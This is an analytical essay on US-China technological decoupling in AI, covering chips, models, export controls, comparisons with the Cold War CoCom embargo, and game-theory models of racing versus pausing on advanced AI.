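# AI rivalry between major powers and the prospect of a new cold war: is technological decoupling stable?

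## What is being separated, and what stability would mean

Technological decoupling is the deliberate cutting of trade, investment and knowledge flows in advanced technology between two economies. The United States and China have been decoupling in artificial intelligence (AI) since October 2022, when Washington barred Chinese buyers from the most powerful AI chips. The separation is uneven. Nvidia, the American market leader in such chips, was still selling some of them to China in October 2026, and programmers in each country build on models from the other. *Washington and Beijing extend trade truce despite simmering tensions* (Rao, 2026) notes that the two presidents met in September for the third time in less than a year. Whether this partial separation is stable depends on which parts have separated and on what "stable" means.

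### Why these two countries

*Geopolitics of AI*, a tracking page by the American research group Epoch AI, puts the United States and China "far ahead of everyone else". Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries together had roughly a tenth. American and Chinese developers also account for nearly all the compute (processing power) used to train the notable models in Epoch AI's database, according to a chart by the commentator Dror Poleg, though the database covers only a selection of models.

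The two rivals are unevenly matched in computing power. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. The supply chain linking the rivals also runs through third countries. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures Nvidia's chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Both products are chokepoints, meaning inputs with so few producers that whoever controls the producers can hurt anyone who needs the input. But neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands trains AI models on a scale close to that of the two rivals.

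### The supply chain from the ground up

In a 2026 analysis, the consultancy BCG divides AI technology into four layers: chips, the cloud infrastructure that houses them, models and applications. Making chips requires minerals and manufacturing equipment, and researchers carry knowledge between all the layers. Which power depends on the other varies across these layers and inputs.

At the bottom layer, the two countries have hardly separated at all, and America depends on China. China mines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and refines an even larger share. Washington wants to end that dependence. *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (García-Herrero, 2026) describes Pax Silica, a coalition that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. But moving production is slow. A 2025 article for the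 Internet Governance Project, by two doctoral students at the University of Manchester, gives two examples. Albemarle, the world's largest lithium producer, paused a planned American refinery because the market looked too uncertain, and Samsung assembles phones in Vietnam with capacitors that still come from China.

The dependence reverses for chipmaking equipment. The finest circuits need ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and chip designers rely on software from the American companies Cadence and Synopsys. Washington has aimed restrictions at both, and they probably constrain China more here than anywhere else in the supply chain. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to improve substantially by 2030 but still not catch Nvidia, because the controls limit the factors that matter most for scaling up.

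Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei's total output of compute, the performance of each chip multiplied by the number made, is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Despite this shortfall, Beijing held back most of the H200s, older but still powerful Nvidia processors, that Washington had approved for sale to ten Chinese companies. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong awaiting approval. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put the American allowance at up to 100,000 per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments and gave no reason.

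Both governments now restrict the same trade, and BCG reports that state-funded data centres in China must use only domestic chips. Software widens the split because most production code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, needs rewriting before it will run on Huawei's chips. But the separation is incomplete. The Chinese lab DeepSeek tuned its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Huawei's chips but trained it at least partly on Nvidia's.

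The size of the US lead in data centres depends on the measure. The United States has 5,427 of them, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to MeriTalk's report on Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. The gap in electrical capacity is much smaller. BCG puts US capacity at over 50 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and China's at 31. Not all of that capacity serves AI, however. For AI computing power, the more relevant measure here, BCG cites an estimated US lead of eight to one, while the writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly seven to one. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest sites, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. US companies also spend more, with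 capital spending by the top technology companies exceeding $400 billion in 2025, against $63 billion in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) nonetheless calls the US lead fragile, because grid capacity, permits and political opposition are holding up construction in the United States.

Chinese companies have made up part of the shortfall by renting computing power abroad. The *South China Morning Post*, cited in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), estimated that the foreign computing power they can access remotely would equal one million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast predates an American rule of November 19, which requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant compute to Chinese-owned companies. Centres already doing so have ninety days to obtain one, so this route will not fully close before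 mid-February 2027. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure behind America's advantage also gives Chinese models a platform to spread.

Models are harder to separate than the hardware they run on. The best American models are only slightly ahead of the best Chinese ones, by 2.7% in the AI Index as of March 2026 or by six to nine months in Wang's estimate of November. Most Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run them. By late 2025, Chinese open models had overtaken American ones in total downloads. Distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also transfers capability across the border, without requiring a download of the stronger model. García-Herrero concludes that policy can restrict access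 to hardware, but that software crosses borders too easily for a complete separation.

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that American and Chinese developers adopted open models from each other's countries, and that researchers in both countries engaged with Chinese models at broadly similar rates. American patents, however, often mention LLaMA, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies leave Chinese names out of their filings from legal caution, and that real commercial use is greater. That is plausible, since researchers at American companies do work with these models in their papers. But patents cannot show whether a company avoided Chinese models or used them without naming them.

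Restrictions by either country could still split this layer. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable. In June 2026 the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend all foreigners' access to a new model, and the company had to suspend access for every customer.

Researchers still move between the two countries, and the best-known flow is from China to America. Wang writes that many Chinese researchers join American labs for the salaries, the colleagues and the much larger supply of compute, so China also loses researchers because of its chip shortage. But the AI Index found that America's pull on global talent has weakened, and the Manchester students reported fewer joint projects and fewer Chinese publications citing American research.

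Users can see the split in applications. Apple works with Alibaba for its AI features in China and with OpenAI in its other markets. Georgia's public university system put DeepSeek on its list of prohibited applications, next to TikTok and WeChat. Robotics is the exception, because the Manchester students found that the United States relies on Chinese manufacturing in that field. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

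A layer seems to separate when one side can stop the flow and can also bear the consequences. The United States can do without Chinese orders for Nvidia's chips, but it still needs Chinese refineries for minerals. The fact that files can't be stopped at a border as physical goods can would explain why models haven't separated, but it wouldn't explain minerals, which are as physical as chips.

### From the first controls to December 2026

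American export controls, which forbid selling certain goods or services abroad without a government licence, have grown "in fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools came in October 2022. A year later Washington extended them to the weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first set, and it added more restrictions in 2024. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration said in May it would not enforce. The trade war of 2025 brought triple-digit tariffs, as ChinaTechNews's *US says China trade truce extended as Trump welcomes Xi* (2026) notes, before the two governments reached a truce in Busan, South Korea, that autumn. In December President Trump announced that he would allow sales of H200 chips to China.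 *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued by BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, put this into effect on January 15. BIS would now review applications to sell H200-class chips to China case by case instead of presuming denial. On November 19, 2026, Washington tightened the controls again. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists, besides the licences for remote access, new requirements for chips going to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, from which Washington fears they will be diverted to China.

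### Decoupling and de-risking

De-risking means reducing one's dependence on a rival for selected critical goods while other trade continues. It is narrower than decoupling and addresses a different worry. The American chip controls are decoupling in the full sense. They are meant to limit what China can build, and they don't reduce American dependence, because the United States does not rely on China for advanced processors. The search for minerals outside China is de-risking. Beijing's reluctance to let in the H200 also appears to be de-risking, as AsiaOne attributes it to a wish to depend less on American technology.

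In practice, de-risking can turn into decoupling, because a country can de-risk one layer after another until little trade is left. Chan (2026), in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, described China's approach to AI as "full-stack", starting with chips and compute infrastructure. If this approach succeeds, the outcome will be much like the one US chip controls are producing. The Manchester students propose tracking the process without considering motives, by asking whether the two countries work together less, whether each relies less on the other, and whether their technologies are diverging. Chips are moving towards decoupling on all three measures, and models much less so.

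### Three senses of stability

Asking whether decoupling is stable may mean asking any of three questions. The simplest is about durability, or whether the separation will hold, deepen or unravel. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2, 2026) sets out two courses for American policy. Washington could use the controls as a bargaining chip with Beijing, which would tend to unravel the separation, or enforce them robustly, which would tend to deepen it. Rhodium Group thinks a middle path is more likely than either. A durable separation isn't necessarily a good one, since a split into two hostile blocs that never traded again would also be durable.

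Stability could also mean that the separation makes war less likely. The absence of war since 2022 does not show whether it does, because today's risk has to be compared with the risk the same two countries would run if they were more entangled, and nobody can observe that directly.

The third sense of stability is restraint, meaning that the arrangement leaves room to limit dangerous development, for example by slowing the most hazardous work, testing models longer before release, or warning the rival when something goes wrong. Governments may have this room and still not use it.

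An arrangement can do well in one sense and badly in another, as did the truce that Trump and Xi extended at their Washington summit in September 2026. It left some room for restraint. ChinaTechNews's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had discussed a formal AI dialogue with the Chinese leadership, including a channel for serious AI incidents. The truce did poorly on durability. The extension added only two months to a truce due to lapse on November 10, and nine days into those two months the new American chip rule deepened the separation anyway. The truce also did little for peace. Open Magazine's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) noted a pledge of "strategic stability" alongside unresolved differences over Taiwan, the island where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips.

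## How far the AI rivalry resembles the Cold War

In September 2026, Trump and Xi pledged "strategic stability", a phrase from the nuclear diplomacy of the Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union, which lasted from the late 1940s until about 1990. Politicians and historians often compare the AI rivalry to the Cold War. The comparison matters to the question of stability because the two superpowers kept their advanced technologies apart for some four decades and never fought each other directly. But people who make it tend to combine two claims, one about the competition, which they call an arms race, and one about the technological separation. On separation, the Cold War offers evidence as well as an analogy, because the West ran a technology embargo against the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994 and historians have studied the results.

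### Is it an arms race?

In an arms race, as scholars use the term, rivals build up weapons in response to each other. The United States and China are rivals, but AI as a whole is not a weapon. It is a general-purpose technology that, like electricity, has uses across the whole economy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that scholars tend to reject the "arms race" label for this reason. Many of them write of a "technology race" instead.

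Spending patterns suggest that the AI rivalry is more commercial than the Cold War arms race was. Private AI investment in the United States approached $300 billion in 2025, while federal AI contracts came to a little over $7 billion in 2026, according to Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026). Only part of that $7 billion is military. But the figures understate the military side because an army can use a model that a company built for office work, whereas nuclear warheads were not first developed for civilian customers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson cites press accounts that the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude alongside Maven, Palantir's targeting system, in the 2026 war against Iran.

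The label fits military AI better, and Hatz notes that scholars accept this narrower use. He and Heeks report in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* that the Pentagon's 2023 strategy for adopting AI aimed at "decisive superiority on the battlefield", and that China's armed forces have been preparing for what they call "intelligentized warfare". Such statements show that the two militaries watch each other, but not that either would spend less if the other stopped. There are other reasons to want the technology, since Russia and Ukraine have both used drones that can pick out and destroy targets without a human's explicit permission.

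Commercial rivalry drives much of the AI competition outside the military. Ferguson describes two races, one between the superpowers and one among a handful of American companies. If China dropped out, the companies would still compete with each other for customers. There is probably an arms race in military AI, but it is part of a much larger commercial competition.

### The case for the comparison

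A rivalry can resemble the Cold War without being an arms race. Hal Brands, a historian of American foreign policy, is among the best-known defenders of the idea that a new cold war has begun, which is the premise of a book he edited, *Lessons from the New Cold War* (2025). In *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China* (2025), he argues that contests between great powers are fundamentally technological, because whoever leads in the most important technologies of a period usually sets the rules for that period. On this view, the breadth of AI doesn't count against the comparison, because the Cold War was also a contest between whole economies, and commercial technology contributed to military strength then as it does now.

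The rivalry also resembles the Cold War in structure. Two countries are far ahead of the rest, and each is building a bloc. Al Majalla reports that governments and companies could freely combine American and Chinese components until recently, but that Washington and Beijing are now making this harder. Washington has increasingly tied access to American AI to wider negotiations on trade and security. Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to some of China's advanced AI in July 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by Al Majalla.

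Ideology is a weaker point of resemblance. Some American commentators present AI as a contest between democracy and autocracy, in which the leading country will shape how governments everywhere watch and manage their citizens. But Fair Observer's *Cold War II Has No Script* (2026) argues that the competition is defensive and that neither side now offers the world a mission comparable to consumer capitalism or communist equality. It argues that this makes the situation more dangerous.

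Prestige may matter more. In a 2022 study included in Hatz's survey, Joslyn Barnhart stressed the role of prestige in the space race, when the Americans and Soviets competed to put satellites and then people into space. She suggested that the AI rivalry might work similarly. A government that wants prestige may spend more than its security requires, and may care about being first even where coming second would do it little harm. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House promised to win the AI race "just like we won the space race".

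The space race, however, had a goal everyone could see. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, grant that "race" suited a contest to plant a flag on the Moon. AI has no equivalent. If the two governments are competing for prestige, each new model gives the government that is behind a chance to reopen the contest, so it could last as long as the labs keep releasing models.

The most alarming parallel is the fear of a decisive lead. Ferguson compares the present to the years from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. His example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. In June 2026, Ferguson estimated that the United States would have such a model for at least six months before China did. He argues that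 China's leaders might reasonably fear an American cyberattack during that time and act first, most obviously by taking control of the waters around Taiwan. He wants the two governments to negotiate limits on AI before that happens, and notes that the Soviets would not discuss limits on their weapons until they had caught up.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) uses the same four years to argue the opposite case, that if even the nuclear monopoly ended that quickly, no lead in AI will bring lasting dominance. It estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12 to 14 months to two to three, even though Washington tightened its chip controls over that period. (Wang's estimate, from November, is six to nine months.) The two arguments are compatible, because a lead can be too short to win anything lasting and still long enough to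 frighten the side that is behind.

### The case against

Colin Kahl, a political scientist at Stanford, makes the best-known case against the comparison in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). He argues that the United States and China are competing in several areas at once, and that an advantage in one does not automatically carry over to the others. America leads in the most capable models and in computing power. China could lead in spreading cheaper models around the world and in putting AI into robots, factories and vehicles. Kahl and Mitre counted at least five separate races in an earlier essay, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, including those to bring AI into the economy and into national security organisations. Kahl expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with two leaders that are strong in different areas.

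Kahl's disagreement with the new cold war thesis is narrower than the title suggests. He still sees two dominant powers in a long competition with military stakes, which is roughly what the Cold War was. But he rejects the idea of a single finish line and a single winner, and his real disagreement is with the White House, whose plan treats AI as a contest that somebody will win.

The law professors Arbel and Tokson make the stronger claim that a lead in AI tends to undo itself because knowledge leaks, so advancing faster can also help a rival advance. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. But the release showed competitors that the approach succeeded at scale, and four months later DeepSeek had a model of the same kind.

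Arbel and Tokson admit that some technological leads last. The West has kept its lead in extreme ultraviolet lithography and stealth aircraft for decades because those depend on factories, enormous investment and skills that nobody can write down. This matters for decoupling because the lead in AI rests partly on ideas, which leak, and partly on chips, which come from the kind of industry where leads have lasted. Arbel and Tokson expect ideas to matter more. If computing power limits progress more than ideas do, their argument is much weaker.

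They also consider whether an AI system might improve itself, so that a small lead would compound into a large one. They doubt that progress would be fast enough, since hardware and electricity would limit it, and they think a rival would catch up once its own systems reached the same stage. The second argument assumes the leader takes no decisive action in the meantime, but Ferguson thinks Beijing fears such action.

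The AI rivalry also differs from the Cold War in who runs it. Governments built the nuclear arsenals, whereas private companies build America's leading AI models and the state influences them mostly through investment, contracts and regulation. China is closer to the Cold War pattern. Al Majalla cites reports of a five-year, $295 billion Chinese programme for AI infrastructure, in which state-backed bodies play a much larger role. Private ownership makes it harder for Washington to restrain its own side than it was when the state owned the weapons. Hatz adds that software is difficult to detect and that experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, while nobody doubted what a nuclear bomb would do.

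Trade between the United States and China grew from $5.2 billion in 1982 to $690.6 billion in 2022, according to Ramon Marks's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* (2023). The Soviet economy was never connected to the West on anything like this scale, largely by choice. Stalin refused to let his bloc join the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Europe.

The American public doesn't yet feel that it is in a new cold war either. David Feith, who defends the new cold war view, conceded during Trump's second term that there had been no "Sputnik moment", a shock like the Soviet satellite launch of 1957, which jolted Americans into a national effort.

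The term "cold war" may be too loose to settle whether it fits. The Alexander Hamilton Society's *To Win the "New Cold War" Forget the "First Cold War"* quotes the writer Robert Kaplan, who calls the contest with China "nothing less than a new cold war", and the scholar Nick Bisley, who expects something more complex that will last much longer. Both describe a long and dangerous rivalry. The differences from the Cold War matter more than the name for judging stability, and the largest are the volume of trade and the role of private companies. Hatz takes a similar view of the nuclear analogy, which she finds useful partly because it shows which Cold War policies would fail for AI.

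### Does talk of a race create one?

Some critics go further and say that comparing the AI rivalry to the Cold War is helping to produce a new one. Arbel and Tokson call the AI race a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. A government that thinks it is in a race spends more. Its rival takes the spending as a sign of hostile intent and spends more too, and the first government sees this as confirming its belief. This is a case of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival less safe and provoke a response.

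Other critics, including many in He and Heeks's review of 62 academic publications, argue that cold war talk serves technology companies and defence contractors, chiefly by weakening the case for regulation. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how this works in the United States. OpenAI warned the government in March 2025 of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". That year Congress considered, but did not pass, a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters said that without it America would lose the race to China.

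The same talk has also encouraged restrictions on China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after the release of ChatGPT, Biden administration officials took up the idea that human-level AI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. This belief led easily to using chips as a chokepoint, and so helped bring about the decoupling that this section compares with the Cold War.

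But He and Heeks found that some critics of the narrative accept that part of it rests on genuine security concerns. Models that find software flaws, for example, are useful to hackers whatever the competition is called. The strongest version of the critics' charge, that the phrase "AI cold war" started the rivalry, also gets the order of events wrong. Washington named China a "strategic competitor" in its 2017 National Security Strategy, and He and Heeks trace the phrase to a *Wired* article of October 2018. The phrase may still have drawn AI further into the rivalry.

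A threat can be exaggerated and still be real. During the Cold War, American officials based policy on a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap". Both gaps turned out to be fictional, but the Soviet bombers and missiles existed. Beijing officially condemns talk of a new cold war as a smear, but its military experts call AI-enabled combat a focal point of competition between major powers. Rejecting the phrase has not kept China out of that competition. Dropping it in Washington might slow the competition and make regulation easier, but would be unlikely to end the rivalry.

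### How the Western embargo worked

The United States and its allies ran their embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The fullest description from the time is *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress. The founders agreed on the framework in November 1949, and by 1953 the members were the United States, Canada, Japan and most of Western Europe. CoCom had no treaty and could not punish anyone. Its members met in Paris, mostly in secret, and the OTA believed they had a gentlemen's agreement to follow unanimous decisions.

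The members kept three lists. Two covered weapons and nuclear materials, and caused little argument. The third covered industrial goods with military uses, such as jet engines and computers, and was divided into three groups. Members agreed not to sell goods in the first group without special permission. They could sell those in the second in limited quantities, and those in the third freely as long as they watched how the buyer used them. From 1954 the members reviewed the lists every few years. Any member could propose adding or deleting an item, and others could make counterproposals.

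In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno draw on Cold War history to warn that controls on a few critical technologies tend to spread to others, because civilian and military industry are hard to separate and politicians compete to look tough. The Biden administration promised a "high fence" around a "small yard", meaning strict controls on a narrow set of technologies, but they expect that set to keep growing.

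CoCom's embargo list grew in a crisis and shrank when tension eased and European exporters pushed back. According to the OTA chapter, it went from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. By July 1958 it was down to 118, and from the mid-1960s to 1976 it stayed at around 150. A count of items can hide a change in scope, though. In the late 1970s the Pentagon began to focus on the knowledge needed to design and make things, and one influential report argued for controlling even computers in ordinary commercial use because, it said, they prepared Soviet society to exploit advanced technology. Lind and Mastanduno are right that the reasoning behind controls has no natural stopping point, but in CoCom's case the allies limited how far the controls went.

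### How allies bargained for exceptions

The allies did much of their bargaining through exceptions. If a company wanted to sell something on the embargo list, its government could ask CoCom for permission to make that one sale. The members considered such requests every week, and any one of them could block a sale, but they rarely did. In 1977 they rejected 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31. The value of approved exceptions rose from $8 million in 1968 to $214 million in 1977, only partly because of inflation.

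Computers accounted for 63% of that value in 1977, up from 23% in 1971. American companies dominated the computer industry, so the United States filed about half of all requests for exceptions to the embargo, even though it argued hardest for a strict one. Washington took so long over other countries' requests that some foreign officials and businesspeople suspected it of holding up sales to help American companies. It also claimed the right to approve the resale of American goods already abroad, so a French company with an American component in its product needed a licence from Washington as well.

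The United States kept Britain, a reluctant partner, in the Cold War system of export controls by compromising on computers. The British government was paying about half the cost of its companies' research on high-performance computers and wanted markets for the results. According to the Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War*, Washington let Britain sell slower machines to the East but kept tight control of the faster ones. The recent licences for Nvidia's H200 follow much the same logic, since they let China buy an older chip but not the newest ones.

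China was also a target of CoCom, and at times faced stricter rules than the Soviet Union. Gong (2025), in *Computers for China*, used archives in several countries to trace how those rules broke down. In October 1968 Japan told the Americans that it would not accept tighter controls on computers for China, and the American delegates replied that China should get no computers at all. But the Chinese market was attractive, and the allies hurried to sell after President Nixon began to seek better relations with Beijing. Japan's prime minister, Tanaka Kakuei, hoped to take computers as gifts when he visited in 1972, though CoCom would not allow it. The list of items that CoCom members treated more strictly when the buyer was China shrank from 42 in 1969 to only computers by March 1975.

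Gong concludes that the allies dismantled the embargo on China by competing for sales while using CoCom to agree on what each could safely sell. The case suggests that a separation can break down quickly once the leading power changes its mind about the target, even if the target is still a communist state with nuclear weapons.

### Leaks and the Soviet choice to copy

Goods also reached the Soviet bloc without permission. The Insider describes a route through neutral Austria and says some members became more relaxed about the embargo during the détente of the 1970s. The OTA mentions a French sale of semiconductor technology to Poland that American rules would have forbidden. In the most notorious case, which came to light in 1987, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets advanced milling machines that helped them make quieter submarine propellers. Marks cites an estimate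 that the United States might have to spend as much as $8 billion on new ways of tracking the submarines.

East German spies brought home Western knowledge as well as goods. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, studied information that East German informants sent from the West between 1970 and 1989. They estimate that without it East Germany's productivity, relative to West Germany's, would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. Most of the benefit came from a few high-quality pieces of information, and the gains were especially large in industries already close to the Western frontier. This suggests that espionage could undermine efforts to contain China, whose AI companies are much closer to the frontier than most East German industries were. But even with espionage, East Germany was well behind the West when it collapsed.

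The Soviet computer industry shows how copying can keep a country behind. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010), a master's thesis in history, argues that Soviet computing was a real challenge to the West in the late 1950s. By the mid-1960s the gap had widened, and Soviet leaders were looking for ways to cut the cost of research. In 1967 they passed a resolution that made importing foreign computers part of their plan for the industry, which historians have called the "make-or-take" decision. The state then shifted its effort from designing original computers to reverse-engineering Western ones.

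The result was the Ryad series, which Time magazine described as close copies of the IBM 360, introduced in 1964. The Ryad machines were still the most advanced computers in general Soviet use in the second half of the 1970s. A country that copies a product can start only after the original is on sale, and the original may be obsolete by the time the copy is ready. Mikhail Sulim, a former Soviet deputy minister for the radio industry, later said that of the two possible paths "we chose the wrong one".

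Cappiello's account challenges the usual case for strict controls. The Soviet decision came within months of the United States relaxing its controls to allow sales to Eastern Europe of production lines for low-performance computers. Cappiello argues that the prospect of buying Western technology persuaded Moscow to abandon its own, so relaxing controls did more to leave the Soviets dependent than refusing sales did. The timing is consistent with her argument but doesn't show that one decision caused the other, and she accepts that Soviet designers were unlikely to catch up anyway.

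Supporters of chip sales to China reason similarly today. Kahl says the H200 decision rests on the hope that "good enough" American chips will bring in revenue and entrench American standards while the United States keeps its lead. Beijing held back most of those chips at the border, which was roughly the opposite of Moscow's choice in 1967.

### What the embargo achieved, and why it lasted

Historians generally credit CoCom with some effect, but they can't say how much. Lind and Mastanduno collect the main estimates. Philip Hanson, whose study of Soviet technology imports they treat as authoritative, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that they contributed to an American lead in electronics of about two to five years. But Mountain was assessing his own programme,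 and soon afterwards the CIA found that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in using integrated circuits for weapons. Leese (2023) is more favourable, arguing that the computer embargo put the Soviets at a disadvantage, which President Reagan then exploited by showing off weapons full of computers.

Even on the generous estimates, CoCom only delayed the Soviet Union, which remained a dangerous military rival throughout. CSET's *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence* therefore calls export controls "a delaying measure" and adds that they are futile if a partner country will sell the same thing.

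Lind and Mastanduno think the main reason for the gap was the Soviet economy's failure to absorb and spread the technology it did obtain. Better access to Western machines would not have fixed that failure. Time's account of everyday Soviet computing supports their explanation. The Soviet State Bank was the largest banking operation in the world but had no modern computerised system for processing cheques. Aeroflot bought two American computers in 1975 for international reservations but had still not computerised domestic bookings.

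If they are right, CoCom looks more effective than it was because the Soviet Union was bad at using technology. China is much better at it, and Chinese companies now build on what they acquire. The Hoover Institution, however, argues that China has organisational problems similar to the Soviet ones, which hinder its own innovation and the spread of imported technology. But DeepSeek matched a new kind of American model in four months, while the Soviets were still relying on copies of the IBM 360 more than a decade after IBM launched it.

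Marks argues that the embargo lasted 45 years because there was so little trade to cut, and the figures for the early years support him. In 1949 Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion, while American aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion. The allies had far more to lose by offending Washington than by giving up sales to the East. American law provided for ending aid to countries that broke the embargo, though no president ever did so.

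The small volume of trade can't be the whole explanation, however. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, yet CoCom survived for another 39 years. The German and French officials the OTA interviewed complained about American delays and inconsistency, but none of them questioned the need to keep weapons from communist countries, and several thought that turning CoCom into a formal organisation would destroy it. CoCom seems to have lasted because its members adapted it. As trade grew, they approved more exceptions and shortened the lists, but kept the controls they all believed in. The Soviet collapse removed their shared enemy, and they dissolved CoCom in 1994. Its replacement lets each member decide for itself what to sell.

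Today's controls target only chips, the tools for making them and some related goods, so the United States is giving up much less than its $690.6 billion total trade with China would suggest. But the trade that continues lets China retaliate by withholding the refined rare earths that American factories still need. The Soviet Union sold the West too little to hurt it much by stopping.

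## When rivals race and when they hold back

CoCom slowed the Soviet bloc's technology, but it did not settle how fast the West should develop its own. Washington faces the same choice over AI. If it held back on the most dangerous work, Beijing might do the same, or might use the time to get ahead. Since 2013 philosophers, economists and policy analysts have studied this choice with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Most of their models concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all human mental work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass people at it. The models are relevant to stability, in the sense of restraint, because they can show when even a purely self-interested government would want to slow down.

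### The first model

Most later models of AI races build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to develop the first transformative AI. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the less careful the winner was, the likelier a disaster. In equilibrium, no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that adding teams can increase the danger, as can greater enmity, meaning how much a team minds losing to another. This is especially so if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also increases when the teams know more about each other.

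*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* later qualified that result. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners to win if they learn that they are close. Published estimates put the best American and Chinese models between two and nine months apart, which probably counts as close.

The 2013 model also assumes that a disaster is never worse than losing to a sworn enemy. This favours racing, because a team that hates its rival enough has little reason to be careful. Later models drop this assumption, which explains most of their disagreement with the 2013 model.

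### A worked example

An example with illustrative numbers shows why the severity of a catastrophe matters so much. Two equally capable countries each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause until they can build it safely. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0. Each country that races adds an independent 15% chance of a catastrophe in which both sides lose C.

If both pause, there is no catastrophe and each has an even chance of winning later, so each can expect 0.5. A country that races alone wins unless a catastrophe happens, so it can expect 0.85 − 0.15C. Its paused rival wins nothing and bears the same risk, so it can expect −0.15C. If both race, they avoid catastrophe 72.25% of the time (0.85 × 0.85) and each wins in half of those cases, so each can expect 0.361 − 0.2775C.

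| One country's result | Formula | C = 1 | C = 2.5 | C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Both race | 0.361 − 0.2775C | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.47 |
| It pauses alone | −0.15C | −0.15 | −0.38 | −0.45 |

When C is below 2.33, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is the better choice for each country whatever its rival does, so both race, although both would do better if both paused. When C is between 2.33 and 2.83, it is a trust game, also called a stag hunt, in which a country prefers to pause if it expects its rival to pause and otherwise prefers to race. This game has two equilibria, one in which both countries pause and one in which both race. When C is above 2.83, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

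In the trust game, whether a country should pause depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause. When C is 2.5, it should pause if it puts that chance above 63%. When C is 2.75, the threshold falls to 15%.

The results depend on two assumptions. One is that a second racer adds to the danger. If only the winner's carelessness matters, a country whose rival is already racing adds no risk by joining in, so racing is always the best reply to racing. The trust game still begins at 2.33 but has no upper limit, so no catastrophe is bad enough to make a country pause alone.

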